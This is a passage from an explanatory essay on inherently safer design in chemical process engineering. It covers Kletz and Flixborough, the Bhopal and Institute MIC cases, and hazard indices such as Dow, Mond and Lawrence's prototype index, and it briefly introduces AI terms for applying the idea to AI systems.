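# Can AI systems be made inherently safer, and how would that be measured?

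## The idea of inherent safety, and the AI terms needed to apply it

Inherent safety is an approach to engineering in which designers try to remove or reduce the hazards in a process before they consider how to guard against them. Engineers usually call it inherently safer design. It was developed in the chemical industry and goes back to Trevor Kletz, a British safety adviser at the company ICI, and to a 1974 explosion at a plant that made an ingredient of nylon.

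### Flixborough and what Kletz saw in it

The Nypro works at Flixborough, in England, blew air through hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, in a row of six reactors. In March 1974 the staff found a crack in reactor No. 5, removed the reactor and bridged the gap with a bypass pipe to keep production going. On the afternoon of Saturday 1 June the bypass ruptured, possibly after a fire on a smaller pipe nearby, and the escaping cyclohexane formed a cloud that ignited. NSPE, the American society of professional engineers, puts the release at 40 tons. The explosion killed 28 workers, 18 of them in the control room, according to *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, by Britain's safety regulator, HSE. It would have killed more on a weekday, when the office block was full.

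The regulator found that nobody had drawn the modification, done calculations for the dog-legged pipe or its flexible bellows, or pressure-tested the result, and that the control room had not been designed to survive a major accident. None of the many failings it listed concerned the quantity of cyclohexane in the plant. The wider profession reacted similarly. Lawrence (1996), in *Quantifying Inherent Safety of Chemical Process Routes*, recalls that after Flixborough, and after the later disaster at Bhopal, most published proposals were for more alarms, fire protection and trips (devices that shut equipment down automatically).

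Kletz looked at the quantity of cyclohexane in the plant. Only about 6% of it reacted on each pass through the reactors, so the plant had to circulate nearly 17 tonnes to convert one tonne, and its vessels had to be big enough to hold all of it. At 50% conversion, the plant would have had to circulate two tonnes. The designers kept conversion low because the reaction was slow and pushing it further made unwanted by-products. Still, *Trevor Kletz*, a 2012 profile by Flavell-While, reports Kletz's argument that the explosion was so devastating because an inefficient process needed a large stock of hazardous material, and that the best remedy was to raise the conversion and cut the stock.

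He made the general case in a 1977 lecture, published the next year as "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". He asked whether plants needed such large quantities of flammable or toxic material, whether they could use something less hazardous, and whether the high temperatures and pressures were necessary.

The underlying facts were not new. Robin Turney, a safety consultant, told Flavell-While that engineers already understood the importance of inventory (the amount of material a plant holds) and operating conditions, but had no concept that tied them together. Kletz changed the order of the questions by starting with the hazard itself. Until then, designers had taken the hazard as given and worked on procedures, interlocks and emergency response. In the 1978 paper, which Dennis Hendershot quotes at length in a primer for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012), Kletz wrote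 that "we have accepted whatever inventory was called for by the design".

Kletz's proposal was more modest than the slogan. He wanted low inventory to be one of the aims of a new design, because he argued that designers who tried to reduce it would often succeed. He did not want to ban large inventories. He thought good design and operation could keep them under control where they were essential, and that alternatives would take time and might often prove impossible.

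His household example, which Lawrence retells, is the staircase. Stairs cause more accidents in the home than knives or electrical equipment. A family can make stairs safer with handrails, a child gate and non-slip carpet, or avoid them by living in a bungalow.

### Hazard and risk

The argument depends on the distinction between hazard and risk. A hazard is a property or condition with the potential to cause harm, such as the toxicity of chlorine or the pressure in a gas cylinder. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. *Inherent safety in process plant design* (Heikkilä, 1999) treats risk as probability multiplied by consequence.

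Ammonia, for example, is toxic to breathe and boils at about −33 °C. A plant can keep it liquid by holding it under pressure at ordinary temperature, or by chilling it and storing it at close to atmospheric pressure. If the pressurised tank splits, some of the liquid turns to gas at once and the pressure drives it out. A leak from the cold tank forms a pool, which boils off more slowly. Both Lawrence and a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2012) recommend the cold tank for this reason. Cold storage removes the hazard of pressure, and with it much of the risk that a toxic cloud reaches the neighbours, but the hazard of toxicity remains because the ammonia is just as toxic and there may be just as much of it.

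Now suppose the owner keeps the pressurised tank and surrounds it with gas detectors and emergency valves. The risk falls here too, perhaps just as far. But no hazard has changed, and the lower risk lasts only as long as the detectors and valves work. (The cold tank is not a pure case either. It relies on a refrigeration unit that keeps running.)

An inherently safer design can still carry more risk, as the Sandia slides illustrate with a long journey across a country. An airliner's hazards include 10 kilometres of altitude, a speed of 970 kilometres an hour and tanks full of fuel. A car has far fewer hazards, yet driving kills far more people per kilometre than commercial flying, because airlines control their hazards extremely well. Scoring the two by their hazards alone would wrongly rank driving as the lower risk.

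### Four ways to reduce risk

Process engineers sort risk reduction into four kinds: inherent, passive, active and procedural. A single tank of ammonia can have all four. EPA (2015), the US environmental regulator, mainly distinguishes inherent measures from the other three, which it treats as layers of "add-on" protection.

| Kind | On the ammonia tank | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | The plant uses a 28% solution in water in place of pure ammonia, or keeps less of it | Nobody changes the material, the amount or the conditions |
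| Passive | A containment wall around the tank holds a spill | The wall is intact and large enough |
| Active | A level switch senses that the tank is about to overflow, shuts the feed valve and stops the pump | Sensor, logic, valve and power all work at that moment |
| Procedural | An operator watches the level and closes the feed by hand | A trained person is present, alert and willing to act |

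*Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) reports that in one application, switching from pure ammonia to the 28% solution cut the distance a hazardous cloud would travel after a leak by a factor of up to ten, depending on the weather and the details of the leak. However, the plant must handle about three and a half times the weight of liquid for the same amount of ammonia, and the solution is unsuitable for processes that cannot tolerate water.

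Reliability usually falls from the top of the table to the bottom, though Hendershot adds "but not always". The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), a study of a pesticide plant in West Virginia, gives a better reason to put inherent measures first. All four kinds of measure can make the worst accident less likely, but a smaller or less hazardous inventory also limits how bad that accident can be, which an alarm cannot do. Even if every safeguard fails and the whole stock escapes in the worst possible weather, the maximum harm is lower than it would have been with the original inventory.

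It is not always clear which kind of safety a design provides. Suppose a runaway reaction could reach 120 pounds per square inch, and the designer puts it in a vessel built for 200. Hendershot classifies this as passive protection because the pressure can still occur. Others call it inherently safer because nothing has to detect anything or move. The AIChE primer says the label does not matter if the design is appropriate. That is surely right for a designer, but it is harder to accept for anyone who wants to measure inherent safety, because they have to decide whether the strong vessel counts toward the score.

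### Safer than what, and against which hazard?

Engineers say "inherently safer" rather than "inherently safe" because no process is free of hazards, so they use the term only to compare one design with another. Often the dangerous property is also the useful one. Petrol, for example, has to be flammable to work as a fuel, but a designer can reduce how much of it the plant holds at any one time.

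The comparison must also name a hazard. A process can be better than its rival on toxicity and worse on fire, and the National Research Council points out that a claim about one can't be extended to the other. The result also depends on how much of the supply chain the comparison covers. When the owners rebuilt Flixborough, they replaced the oxidation of cyclohexane with a process that starts from phenol. But manufacturers make phenol by oxidising cumene, another flammable liquid, and Lawrence judges that step to be just as hazardous as the one that exploded, so the change moved the hazard to another company's site.

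Inherent safety is easiest to apply at the concept stage, when the company is still choosing the process route (the raw materials and the sequence of reactions). The Bhopal disaster shows how much that choice can matter. In 1984 about 25 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic intermediate, escaped from a pesticide plant there and killed at least 2,000 people. The plant made its insecticide by reacting methylamine with phosgene to give methyl isocyanate, then adding naphthol. Lawrence describes an alternative that uses the same three raw materials but reacts naphthol with phosgene first and then adds methylamine. This route never produces methyl isocyanate, though it still uses phosgene, which is also dangerous. Changing the route at the concept stage means rewriting two lines of chemistry, while changing it in a finished plant means replacing reactors and piping.

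According to Lawrence, a change that takes an hour or two in flowsheet software can take weeks or months once the detailed design of the equipment has begun. By then, customers may also have tested samples and signed contracts. Improvements remain possible throughout a plant's life, as the AIChE primer notes, but at a late stage most of what engineers can do is add safeguards.

Designers have the most freedom at the concept stage, when they know the least about the design. Heikkilä notes that they know little then beyond the chemicals involved, the intended capacity, the main equipment and a rough range of temperatures and pressures. She and others therefore built inherent safety indices, which are scores calculated from the few properties of a design that are available early. Engineers use these scores to rank the alternatives.

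### Competing definitions

Heikkilä, whose thesis constructs an index for scoring designs, defines an inherently safer design as one that "avoids hazards instead of controlling them". She mainly considers how much hazardous material the plant holds and how many of its operations are hazardous. An engineer can count both from a flowsheet, which makes them suitable for an index.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, wrote a longer definition in 2010 for the US Department of Homeland Security, which was worried about terrorists releasing chemicals on purpose. It defines inherently safer technology, much as Heikkilä does, as technology that permanently eliminates or reduces hazards in order to avoid or reduce the consequences of incidents. But it also requires anyone who claims a technology is inherently safer to state which other technology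 they are comparing it with, which hazards the claim covers, where those hazards are and who might be affected. They must also consider the whole life cycle, including transport and disposal, and any transfer of risk from one population to another. Heikkilä's wording covers only the plant, so the rebuilt Flixborough could count as an improvement under it. The 2010 definition would also require considering the hazards of producing the plant's phenol elsewhere.

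The 2010 definition is looser in another respect. It includes designing a process to reduce the potential for human error or equipment failure, which lowers the chance of an accident but may leave the hazard unchanged. The Sandia slides, which reproduce the definition, likewise say that simplifying a plant is not "first-order" inherent safety because the underlying hazard remains.

The New Jersey Administrative Code, § 7:31-4.12, lists four things that a plant's review of inherently safer technology must cover. Three are familiar: using less material, using less hazardous substances and operating under less hazardous conditions. The fourth is designing equipment and processes to minimise equipment failure and human error. Read literally, that includes a second level switch or a clearer alarm panel, which are add-on safeguards. The National Research Council says that the regulation cites the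 Center's 1996 definition, which is substantially the same as a 2008 version that distinguishes inherent safety from passive, active and procedural controls. New Jersey therefore appears to require reviews to cover more than the definition it cites.

Measurement should use the narrow sense of "inherently safer", which means that a design removes or reduces a named hazard compared with another design. Under a broader sense, an owner could buy a better alarm and report that the plant is inherently safer, even though the hazard is unchanged.

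### The AI terms

Applying the same distinction to artificial intelligence requires a few terms. A *model* is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developers set by training instead of writing rules by hand. *Pretraining* is the first and usually the most expensive stage, in which the model learns language, facts and skills from a very large amount of text and other data. *Fine-tuning* is further training, on much less data, that adjusts how the model behaves, for instance so that it follows instructions or refuses certain requests. A model has *open weights* if its developer publishes the parameters, so that anyone can run and modify the model.

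An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with little human direction. It uses *tools*, which are pieces of software outside the model, such as a web browser, a program that runs code or a company's payment system. A *permission* is something the surrounding system allows the agent to do with a tool. For example, the system might let an agent read the files in a folder but block it from deleting them.

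Developers could try something like Kletz's approach in two ways. Capability removal means trying to build a model that lacks a particular dangerous piece of knowledge or skill. Action restriction means designing the surrounding system so that the model cannot take certain actions, whatever output it produces. It is not obvious whether either one removes a hazard, as a smaller tank does, or is closer to a good alarm, which only warns of it. Nobody can measure what a model can do as simply as an engineer can weigh the cyclohexane in a plant. The questions are whether AI systems can be made inherently safer, how anyone would measure it, and whether such a design would stay in use once customers and competition favor more capable systems.

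## The design principles and the conflicts between them

Engineers usually try to remove or reduce a hazard in four ways, which the Center for Chemical Process Safety calls minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify. Each works by a different physical mechanism and can create or worsen another hazard.

### The four principles

Minimising means reducing the amount of hazardous material or energy held at any one time. The amount of material in a continuous reactor is roughly the flow through it multiplied by the time the material spends inside, so a reaction that finishes in a quarter of the time needs about a quarter of the volume for the same output. Hendershot describes a plant that ran a reaction with chlorine in a stirred tank, then replaced the tank with a loop reactor, which mixes much more intensively. The new reactor was one-third the size, cut the time per batch by 75% and halved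 chlorine consumption, to the theoretical minimum. On those figures, it could make about a third more than the old one. Another company had been storing many tons of phosgene, a toxic gas, between production and use. It built a continuous unit that starts up when the next process needs phosgene and feeds it straight in, with no storage.

Substitution means using a less hazardous material or a different reaction. For many years manufacturers made acrylate esters by the Reppe process, which needs acetylene (reactive and flammable), carbon monoxide, hydrogen chloride and nickel carbonyl, which is toxic and may cause cancer. Most now start by oxidising propylene instead, which leaves fire as the main hazard. Sometimes a change of physical form is enough. A public swimming pool can disinfect its water with a solid chlorinating agent instead of chlorine gas, which can drift into nearby streets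 if it leaks.

Moderating means keeping the material but using it in a less hazardous form or under milder conditions, as with chilled or diluted ammonia. Plastics factories handle pellets because fine powder can form an explosive dust cloud. AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* (2023) gives an example from distillation, in which a plant separates a liquid mixture by boiling it in a tall column. The heating medium cannot make the contents hotter than itself, so if it is never hot enough to bring them to a dangerous pressure, it cannot overpressure the column even when the cooling fails.

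Simplifying means removing parts, steps and choices, so that fewer things can leak or confuse people. One company combined reaction and distillation in a single column in its methyl acetate process. This cut the major pieces of equipment from ten to three and eliminated many of the pumps, pipes and joints that had served them. Simplifying can also be very cheap. AIChE reports that one plant found key relief valves, which release excess pressure, installed backwards after maintenance because the flanges at the two ends were identical. The plant changed the flanges so that each valve would fit only one way.

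### Limitation of effects and error tolerance

*Evolving Essential Inherently Safer Design Assessment Principles Based Fuzzy Inherently Safer Design* (Sarkheil, Azimi and colleagues, 2017) adds two more principles, error tolerance and limiting effects, which it takes from earlier work by Khan and Amyotte. An error-tolerant design withstands faults. For example, a designer might make pipes and joints strong enough for the highest pressure that could build up if somebody closed every outlet. Limiting effects means arranging the site so that a release does less damage, perhaps by letting gravity carry a leak to a safe place or by building a low wall, called a bund or dike, around a tank.

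Sources disagree on whether distance, dikes and blast walls count as inherent safety. Lawrence treats limitation of effects as part of inherently safer design. The National Research Council puts distance from the neighbours under "moderate" but classes the dike as passive protection, while AIChE also puts dikes and blast walls under "moderate". The disagreement is the same as for the strong reactor vessel. A wall has no sensor to fail, but the tank behind it is as hazardous as before, so under the narrow definition the wall is an add-on safeguard.

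Distance is harder to classify. AIChE describes a refinery that moved its control building and offices to a remote location and bought property around the site as a buffer. These changes do not remove the chemical hazard, as AIChE acknowledges, but they put fewer people within reach of it for as long as the refinery keeps the land empty.

### First-order and second-order inherent safety

Inherent safety measures also differ in how much of the hazard they leave. Sarkheil and colleagues describe a sequence in which the designer first tries to eliminate the hazard, which they call first-order inherent safety. If that is not possible, the designer reduces either the severity or the likelihood of an accident, which they call second-order inherent safety. Replacing a flammable solvent with water is first-order with respect to fire, while using half as much solvent is second-order because the remaining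 solvent can still burn.

Designs that lower only the likelihood of an accident are awkward cases. Chilworth Technology, a process safety consultancy, gives an example in its workshop slides. A batch reactor can run away, meaning that the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, if operators add too much raw material. The plant therefore fills the reactor from a small charge tank that holds exactly one batch and overflows back to storage. Somebody would have to fill and empty the tank many times to overcharge the reactor, but the runaway would then be just as bad as it would be without the tank.

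This is surely better than an alarm, and better still than a notice telling operators to watch the level. But the worst possible accident would be just as severe, so a strict measure of hazard would show no improvement.

### When one hazard falls and another rises

Early refrigerators used ammonia, light hydrocarbons or sulfur dioxide, so a leak in a kitchen could poison people or start a fire. In the 1930s manufacturers removed those hazards by switching to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a textbook example of substitution. Decades later, CFCs turned out to damage the ozone layer. Heikkilä repeats Hendershot's observation that people forget CFCs were introduced as the inherently safer choice. Many CFC replacements are better for the environment but more flammable or more toxic.

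The original claim was true of fire and acute poisoning. Nobody had thought to compare refrigerants by their effect on the upper atmosphere, so no scoring system built in the 1930s would have included it. Some manufacturers have since gone back to a hydrocarbon, isobutane, in home refrigerators. They accept that it is flammable and minimise the amount, which can be as little as 120 grams.

Smaller stocks can move a risk off the site. If a plant replaces a large storage tank with a small one, it may no longer have room for the contents of a whole railway tank car, so the supplier sends lorries, which hold roughly a tenth as much. The worst possible accident at the plant is then smaller, but the chemical makes many more journeys, all by road. The National Research Council points out that a crash also happens somewhere nobody has prepared for it. A plant has leak detectors and staff who know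 its few chemicals well, while a public emergency crew may have hundreds of chemicals passing through its district and know little about any of them. Whether the total risk rises depends on the route.

Official checklists do not resolve this. Contra Costa Health's *Inherently Safer Systems Checklist* (2024), from a Californian county that requires such reviews, lists just-in-time deliveries as a way to minimise stock. It also lists making the hazardous material on site from less hazardous ingredients. AIChE's examples of minimising include the opposite, buying a hazardous intermediate instead of making it. Each of these can reduce the hazard at one site but leaves other people with some of it. The same problem arises when waterworks switch from chlorine to bleach, because the bleach factory may then need more chlorine.

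The smaller, faster reactor has a drawback too. Suppose a reaction gives off heat, and a better catalyst lets the designer halve every dimension of the vessel while keeping the same output. The reaction still produces the same heat per hour, but the wall area falls to a quarter, so if the plant cools the vessel through its walls, each square metre must carry away four times as much heat. The vessel also holds only an eighth as much liquid to absorb the heat, so if the cooling stops while the feed continues, the temperature climbs about eight times as fast, and an operator who once had eight minutes to react has about one.

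Minimising the material in a plant leaves less to escape if something goes wrong. But the plant then depends more on fast, reliable controls, which are add-on safeguards. Sarkheil and colleagues cite work by Luyben and Hendershot (2004) showing that shrinking a reactor can make its control unstable, so that a disturbance pushes it into unsafe conditions.

Substitutions and simplifications have similar side effects. Carbon dioxide can replace a toxic, flammable solvent for extracting substances, but only at high pressure. A pump without a shaft seal cannot leak there, but it can overheat quickly if it runs dry, so it may need extra protection.

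### Methyl isocyanate

Methyl isocyanate (MIC), the chemical released at Bhopal, illustrates these conflicts in a real plant. It is a toxic, volatile, flammable liquid that gives off heat when it reacts with water. Bhopal stored it in two 57-cubic-metre tanks and kept a third tank for emergencies and off-specification product, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin. The plant normally chilled the MIC to about 0 °C, using a water-free coolant in case of a leak. MIC was only an intermediate in making the plant's pesticides, and the plant was not producing any when the disaster happened.

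The best explanation for storing so much MIC comes from a plant of similar design at Institute, West Virginia, which Union Carbide built and Bayer later owned. Its MIC unit ran best continuously, for most of the year, but some of its pesticide units needed MIC for only four or five months, some worked in batches, and the unit making the insecticide carbaryl stopped for three days after every twelve so that operators could dissolve the solids in its reactor. Over the years, consumption ranged from about 2 to 45 tonnes a day, while operators could vary MIC output only by a factor of about three. The National Research Council explains that the plant covered the difference with a stock of up to 90 tonnes, or about ten days of normal production.

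An earlier owner, Rhône-Poulenc, calculated that if one full underground tank released its contents, about 115 tonnes, an hour's exposure to the cloud could threaten lives up to 9 miles away.

In August 2008 a vessel in one of the pesticide units exploded and killed two workers. It stood about 70 feet from an MIC tank that normally held some 17 tonnes. The tank was there because two of the pesticide units were far from the MIC unit, so operators pumped a day's supply to it each night. The tank survived, but investigators found that flying debris could have hit a vent pipe and released MIC gas.

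The US Chemical Safety Board then asked the National Research Council to examine the alternatives. The committee included people sympathetic to inherently safer design, such as Hendershot and Paul Amyotte, who wrote a handbook on the subject with Kletz.

From 1961 to 1977, the Institute plant made carbaryl by the same MIC-free route that Lawrence describes as the alternative for Bhopal. In 1978 Union Carbide switched to making carbaryl with MIC, and carbaryl became the plant's largest use of MIC. The older process was highly corrosive, gave a lower yield (86% against 92%) and produced a lot of waste at a time when new federal laws on air and water pollution were beginning to take effect.

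The National Research Council says the switch was a step in the wrong direction if only MIC is considered, but that it might well have reduced the total risk from making carbaryl. Whether it did depends on how much damage the old pollution caused and on how likely and how bad a large MIC release would have been. Nobody had good numbers for either. The two are also hard to compare because the pollution was certain and continuous, while a large release was improbable and potentially catastrophic.

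Other alternatives kept MIC but made it differently. Bayer told the committee that it knew of 29 ways to make MIC and had looked closely at four. None of the four uses phosgene directly, and eliminating that use would have been a gain in itself.

| Process | Main attraction | Main obstacles at Institute |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont | Makes MIC as a gas that the next unit can use at once, with no storage | Impure MIC at start-up; pesticide units built for liquid MIC |
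| Cyanate | Runs in batches, like some of the pesticide units | About 1.5 kg of solid waste per kg of MIC; many small reactors, with more places to leak |
| Bayer's diphenyl carbonate | Simple, with little waste | Needs dimethylurea, not readily available in the United States; makes phenol, which is also hazardous |
| Enichem | No phosgene, even for making the diphenyl carbonate on site | Proven only at under 5% of Institute's scale; also makes phenol |

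DuPont's plant at La Porte, Texas, had only a few pounds of MIC in the system at any moment, but using its process at Institute could have protected the plant's neighbours while exposing farm workers to more pesticide dust. Institute also made aldicarb, a highly toxic pesticide coated onto granules so that users would not breathe in the dust. The coating needed very pure MIC, and impurities could produce more dust. Purifying the gas first would have meant storing some of it, which would have reduced the benefit to the neighbours.

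Around 1990 the owner, Rhône-Poulenc, also considered keeping the chemistry but reducing the stock by giving each of the four pesticide lines its own small MIC unit. Each unit would have held less, but there would have been four places for an accident instead of one, and the company dropped the plan. Storing less also adds risk, because the MIC unit must stop whenever the tank is full and the pesticide units must stop whenever it is empty. Accidents are most likely during start-ups and shutdowns, and the 2008 explosion happened during a start-up.

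In 2009 Bayer announced that it would cut its maximum stock of MIC by 80%, to about 18 tonnes (40,000 pounds). This was a large improvement, but 18 tonnes is still not far below the roughly 25 tonnes that escaped at Bhopal. The committee found no specific analysis behind the figure. Bayer had confirmed that the plant could run with that amount, but apparently had not worked out whether 30,000 or 60,000 pounds would have balanced the danger of a large release against the danger of extra start-ups.

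Bayer's comparison of the processes was not much help either. It rated most features as high, medium or low, and the decision depended largely on three yes-or-no questions: whether a process needed new equipment, needed further research, or required the environmental regulator to approve the pesticides again. Only the existing process had three noes. Any existing process would do well on such questions, whatever its hazards. The comparison left out how much MIC the plant would need to store and the risk of a release into the community.

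The committee concluded that no method was best in every category. It also found that neither Bayer nor the previous owners had assessed inherent safety systematically and completely, and that business conditions and outside pressure had driven most of their decisions. The committee's own comparison was limited because it relied heavily on company files, which ranged from detailed reports to undated handwritten notes, and because the committee lacked the time and cost data for a full analysis. I think the finding about the missing assessment is firmer than the conclusion about the methods, because better data might have shown that one of the alternatives was best overall, at least for a new plant with no existing equipment to preserve.

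In the end nobody had to choose, because in March 2011 Bayer gave up its plan to restart MIC production. Residents had sued in February to stop the restart, and a court had granted a preliminary injunction.

### Why engineers wanted a measure

The residents and the company were judging different risks. In an example from the National Research Council, a plant's owner may accept a small chance of a spill that harms the neighbours to avoid a much higher chance of a fire that wrecks the plant. The neighbours may reject that trade-off. The workers, who could lose their jobs if the plant burned down, might fall somewhere in between. All three could agree on the facts and still disagree about which design is safer.

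Hendershot argues more generally that the hazards of a process are linked, so a change that reduces one always affects the risk from another, for better or worse. Heikkilä takes up this point in her thesis. A design can be safer for some hazards and some people, but it is seldom safer for all. The four principles include no method for weighing a smaller tank against more lorries.

Heikkilä reports that in the 1990s industry was asking how a company could know whether its process followed inherently safe principles, and whether anyone could measure the effect of a change. The inherent safety indices were meant to answer both questions.

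## How inherent safety indices are calculated

Engineers widely used two hazard indices before anyone tried to score inherent safety. The inherent safety indices take many of their scoring tables from those two but need far less information about the plant.

### The Dow and Mond indices

Dow Chemical first issued its Fire and Explosion Index in 1964, based on a classification guide from the insurer Factory Mutual, according to *Application of DOW's fire and explosion index hazard classification guide* (1997). AIChE's *Dow's Fire & Explosion Index Hazard Classification Guide, 7th Edition* (1994) helps users estimate the damage a fire or explosion would do and find the equipment most likely to contribute to one.

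The engineer scores one process unit at a time, such as a reactor. The calculation starts from the material factor, which measures how fast the most hazardous substance in the unit could release energy by burning or reacting. The engineer then works out two more factors from lists of penalties. The list of general process hazards includes reactions that give off heat, enclosed units and poor access or drainage. The list of special process hazards includes dust, corrosion, leaking joints, fired heaters and the quantity of flammable material. Training slides from the chemical company SABIC give the formula:

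*Fire and Explosion Index = material factor × general process hazards factor × special process hazards factor*

The index multiplies its factors, so improving the conditions lowers it more when the material is more dangerous. If the material factor is 16 and the other two factors are 2 and 3, the index is 96. Cutting the last factor from 3 to 2 lowers the index by 32 points, to 64. If the material factor were 4, the same improvement would lower it by only 8 points. Kidam, Hassim and Hurme point out in *Enhancement of Inherent Safety in Chemical Industry* that the main inherent safety indices add their scores instead, which makes them less sensitive to changes in a process.

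ICI's Mond Division developed the Dow index into the Mond Index, which covers a wider range of processes. The engineer divides the plant into units separated by walls, bunds or distance, and identifies the key material in each one. The Mond Index uses the same kinds of penalty as the Dow index and adds factors for layout and toxicity. It produces an overall index and separate indices for fire, explosion inside the unit, explosion of an escaped cloud, and toxicity. The engineer then recalculates all of them with credits for features such as control systems and firefighting equipment.

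Lawrence objects that many of these credits reward add-on safeguards. The scores before the credits are closer to a measure of hazard.

Neither index suits the concept stage, because both need details that a designer does not have yet. The Dow index requires a flowsheet, a site plan and equipment details, while the Mond index requires the distances between units. Both also take time, as a team of four can assess perhaps six to ten units a day. Lawrence considers this a lot of work when designers are still considering several processes.

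Two early attempts aimed for a quicker method. ICI engineers kept the three Mond indices most relevant to inherent safety, but calculating these still required a layout and estimates of vessel sizes. The engineers also converted the results into bands from "light" to "very high", which made comparisons less precise. In 1992 Mansfield proposed a much simpler formula, though he published only an outline. It adds factors for harm to people and harm to the environment, then multiplies the sum by factors for the operating conditions, the simplicity of the process and the simplicity of its controls.

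### The Prototype Index of Inherent Safety

Edwards and Lawrence published the Prototype Index of Inherent Safety in 1993. Kidam and colleagues call it the first index for evaluating inherent safety. Engineers can use it to compare process routes before drawing a flowsheet.

Despite its name, the index measures danger, so a lower score is better. Lawrence explains in his thesis that this gives the scale a natural zero, because no chemical plant can be safer than an empty field, while there is no limit to how dangerous a plant can be.

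He listed 19 properties that might matter, including viscosity and the number of side reactions. He chose seven of these that strongly affect safety and that designers know when they choose a route. Temperature, pressure and yield (the share of the raw material that becomes the wanted product) make up the process score. The other four make up the chemical score.

| Property | How the index scores it |
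|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 from 10 to 30 °C, 1 up to 100 °C, then one more point per 100 °C, to 10 at 900 °C and above; in the cold, 1 from 10 down to −10 °C, 3 down to −25 °C and 10 below that |
| Pressure | 1 up to 90 psi, then one more point per band, in bands of uneven width, to 10 at 6,001–8,000 psi; one more point for each further 2,500 psi |
| Yield | 0 at 100%, 1 at 90–99%, and so on to 10 below 10% |
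| Inventory | 1 up to 250 tonnes, 2 up to 2,500, 3 up to 7,000, and so on to 10 at 80,001–100,000 |
| Toxicity | 0 if the threshold limit value is 10,000 parts per million (ppm) or more, then one more point for each tenfold drop, to 8 below 0.001 ppm |
| Flammability | 0 if the chemical does not burn; 1 if its flash point is above 60 °C; 2 from 37.7 to 60 °C; 3 below 37.7 °C; 4 if it also boils below 37.7 °C |
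| Explosiveness | One point for each 10 percentage points, or part of 10, between the lower and upper explosive limits |

The threshold limit value is the concentration in air that workers can breathe through eight-hour days without harm. The flash point is the lowest temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapour for a flame to ignite it. The explosive limits are the lowest and highest concentrations in air at which a vapour can explode, so a wider gap means more mixtures are dangerous.

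Lawrence took the pressure, inventory and toxicity scores from the Mond Index and the flammability scores from the Dow Index. For temperature, yield and explosiveness, he mostly divided the range into equal steps. He also compressed the Mond scales for pressure and inventory, which run up to 150 and 1,000 points, to a maximum of 10 each. As a result, the maximum score for inventory in the prototype is roughly equal to that for pressure, rather than nearly seven times as high.

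For each reaction step in the route, the engineer adds the scores for temperature, pressure and yield to get a process score. The engineer then adds the scores for the four chemical properties of each substance in the step and keeps only the highest total. The step's score is the process score plus this highest total, and the index is the sum of the scores for all the steps.

Because only the worst chemical in each step counts, a step with one very hazardous substance scores the same as a step with three equally hazardous ones. The step scores are added together, so a longer route nearly always scores higher. Lawrence considered a separate penalty for the number of steps but thought it unnecessary, because adding the scores already penalizes extra steps.

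Inventory is the hardest of the seven to estimate because the vessels do not exist yet. Lawrence assumed the plant runs for 8,000 hours a year and each chemical spends one hour in the reactor unless a better figure is available. He then used the reaction equations to work back from the required output to the amount of each chemical the reactors would hold.

### Scoring six routes to methyl methacrylate

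Lawrence tested the index on methyl methacrylate, a liquid that manufacturers use to make acrylic glass. The conventional route goes through acetone cyanohydrin and has six steps. In the first, methane, ammonia and oxygen react to give hydrogen cyanide and water. For a plant that makes 50,000 tonnes of methyl methacrylate a year, he scored this step as follows.

| Property | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|
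| Temperature | 1,200 °C | 10 |
| Pressure | 3.4 atmospheres (about 50 psi) | 1 |
| Yield | 64% | 4 |
| **Process score** | | **15** |
| Inventory of hydrogen cyanide | 1.69 tonnes | 1 |
| Toxicity | Threshold limit value of 10 ppm | 3 |
| Explosiveness | Limits of 5.6% and 40%, a gap of 34.4 points | 4 |
| Flammability | Flash point and boiling point both below 37.7 °C | 4 |
| **Chemical score** | | **12** |
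| **Step score** | | **27** |

Hydrogen cyanide sets the chemical score because the other substances in the step score less. Methane, for example, scores 8.

The worked example in the thesis gives hydrogen cyanide 3 points for toxicity, but the summary tables give it 4, so the step counts as 28 in the route total. The limit of 10 ppm lies on the boundary between two bands. Using 3 points throughout would lower the route's total from 103 to 101 and leave the order of the six routes unchanged.

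| Route | Step scores | Total | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acetone cyanohydrin | 28, 16, 11, 14, 19, 15 | 103 | 17.2 |
| Ethylene via propionaldehyde | 21, 26, 16, 16 | 79 | 19.8 |
| Propylene | 24, 12, 15, 16 | 67 | 16.8 |
| Ethylene via methyl propionate | 26, 10, 16 | 52 | 17.3 |
| Isobutylene | 17, 17, 15 | 49 | 16.3 |
| Tertiary butyl alcohol | 15, 17, 15 | 47 | 15.7 |

The order depends mostly on the number of steps, which Lawrence found accounts on its own for 94.6% of the variation in the totals, although he compared only six routes. The averages in the last column, which are not part of his method, differ much less than the totals. By average, the acetone cyanohydrin route is only third worst, behind both ethylene routes.

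Adding up the steps is still reasonable, because an extra step usually means more equipment and another intermediate chemical, and so more places for something to go wrong. But a designer who sees a score of 103 should know that it comes largely from the length of the route and only partly from the cyanide.

The chemicals explain some of the order. The propylene route and both ethylene routes use carbon monoxide, which scores 15, and the propionaldehyde route also uses formaldehyde, which has the highest score in the exercise at 17. Hydrogen cyanide scores only 13, even in the summary tables. Formaldehyde and carbon monoxide score higher mainly because their much wider explosive ranges give them 7 points each for explosiveness, compared with 4 for hydrogen cyanide.

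The two lowest-scoring routes are nearly the same process. Their second and third steps score the same, and the alcohol route scores two points lower overall mainly because its first step has a much higher yield.

Inventory does not affect the ranking. The plant makes 6.25 tonnes an hour, so under the one-hour assumption every reactor holds far less than 250 tonnes of any chemical, and every chemical gets one point.

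Missing data lower a score, because the calculation treats a blank as zero. The second step of the methyl propionate route has no figures for temperature, pressure or yield, so its score of 10 comes entirely from methanol. The next route up scores 15 points higher, so filling in the blanks would probably not change the order here, though it could if the scores were closer.

Lawrence later built a second index, after consulting a panel of experts. It covers separation and storage as well as reactions. It estimates how many people a release could kill, instead of adding points for each chemical, and includes scores for the probability of a release and for factors that would change its effects. The probability score makes the index partly a measure of risk.

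### Heikkilä's Inherent Safety Index

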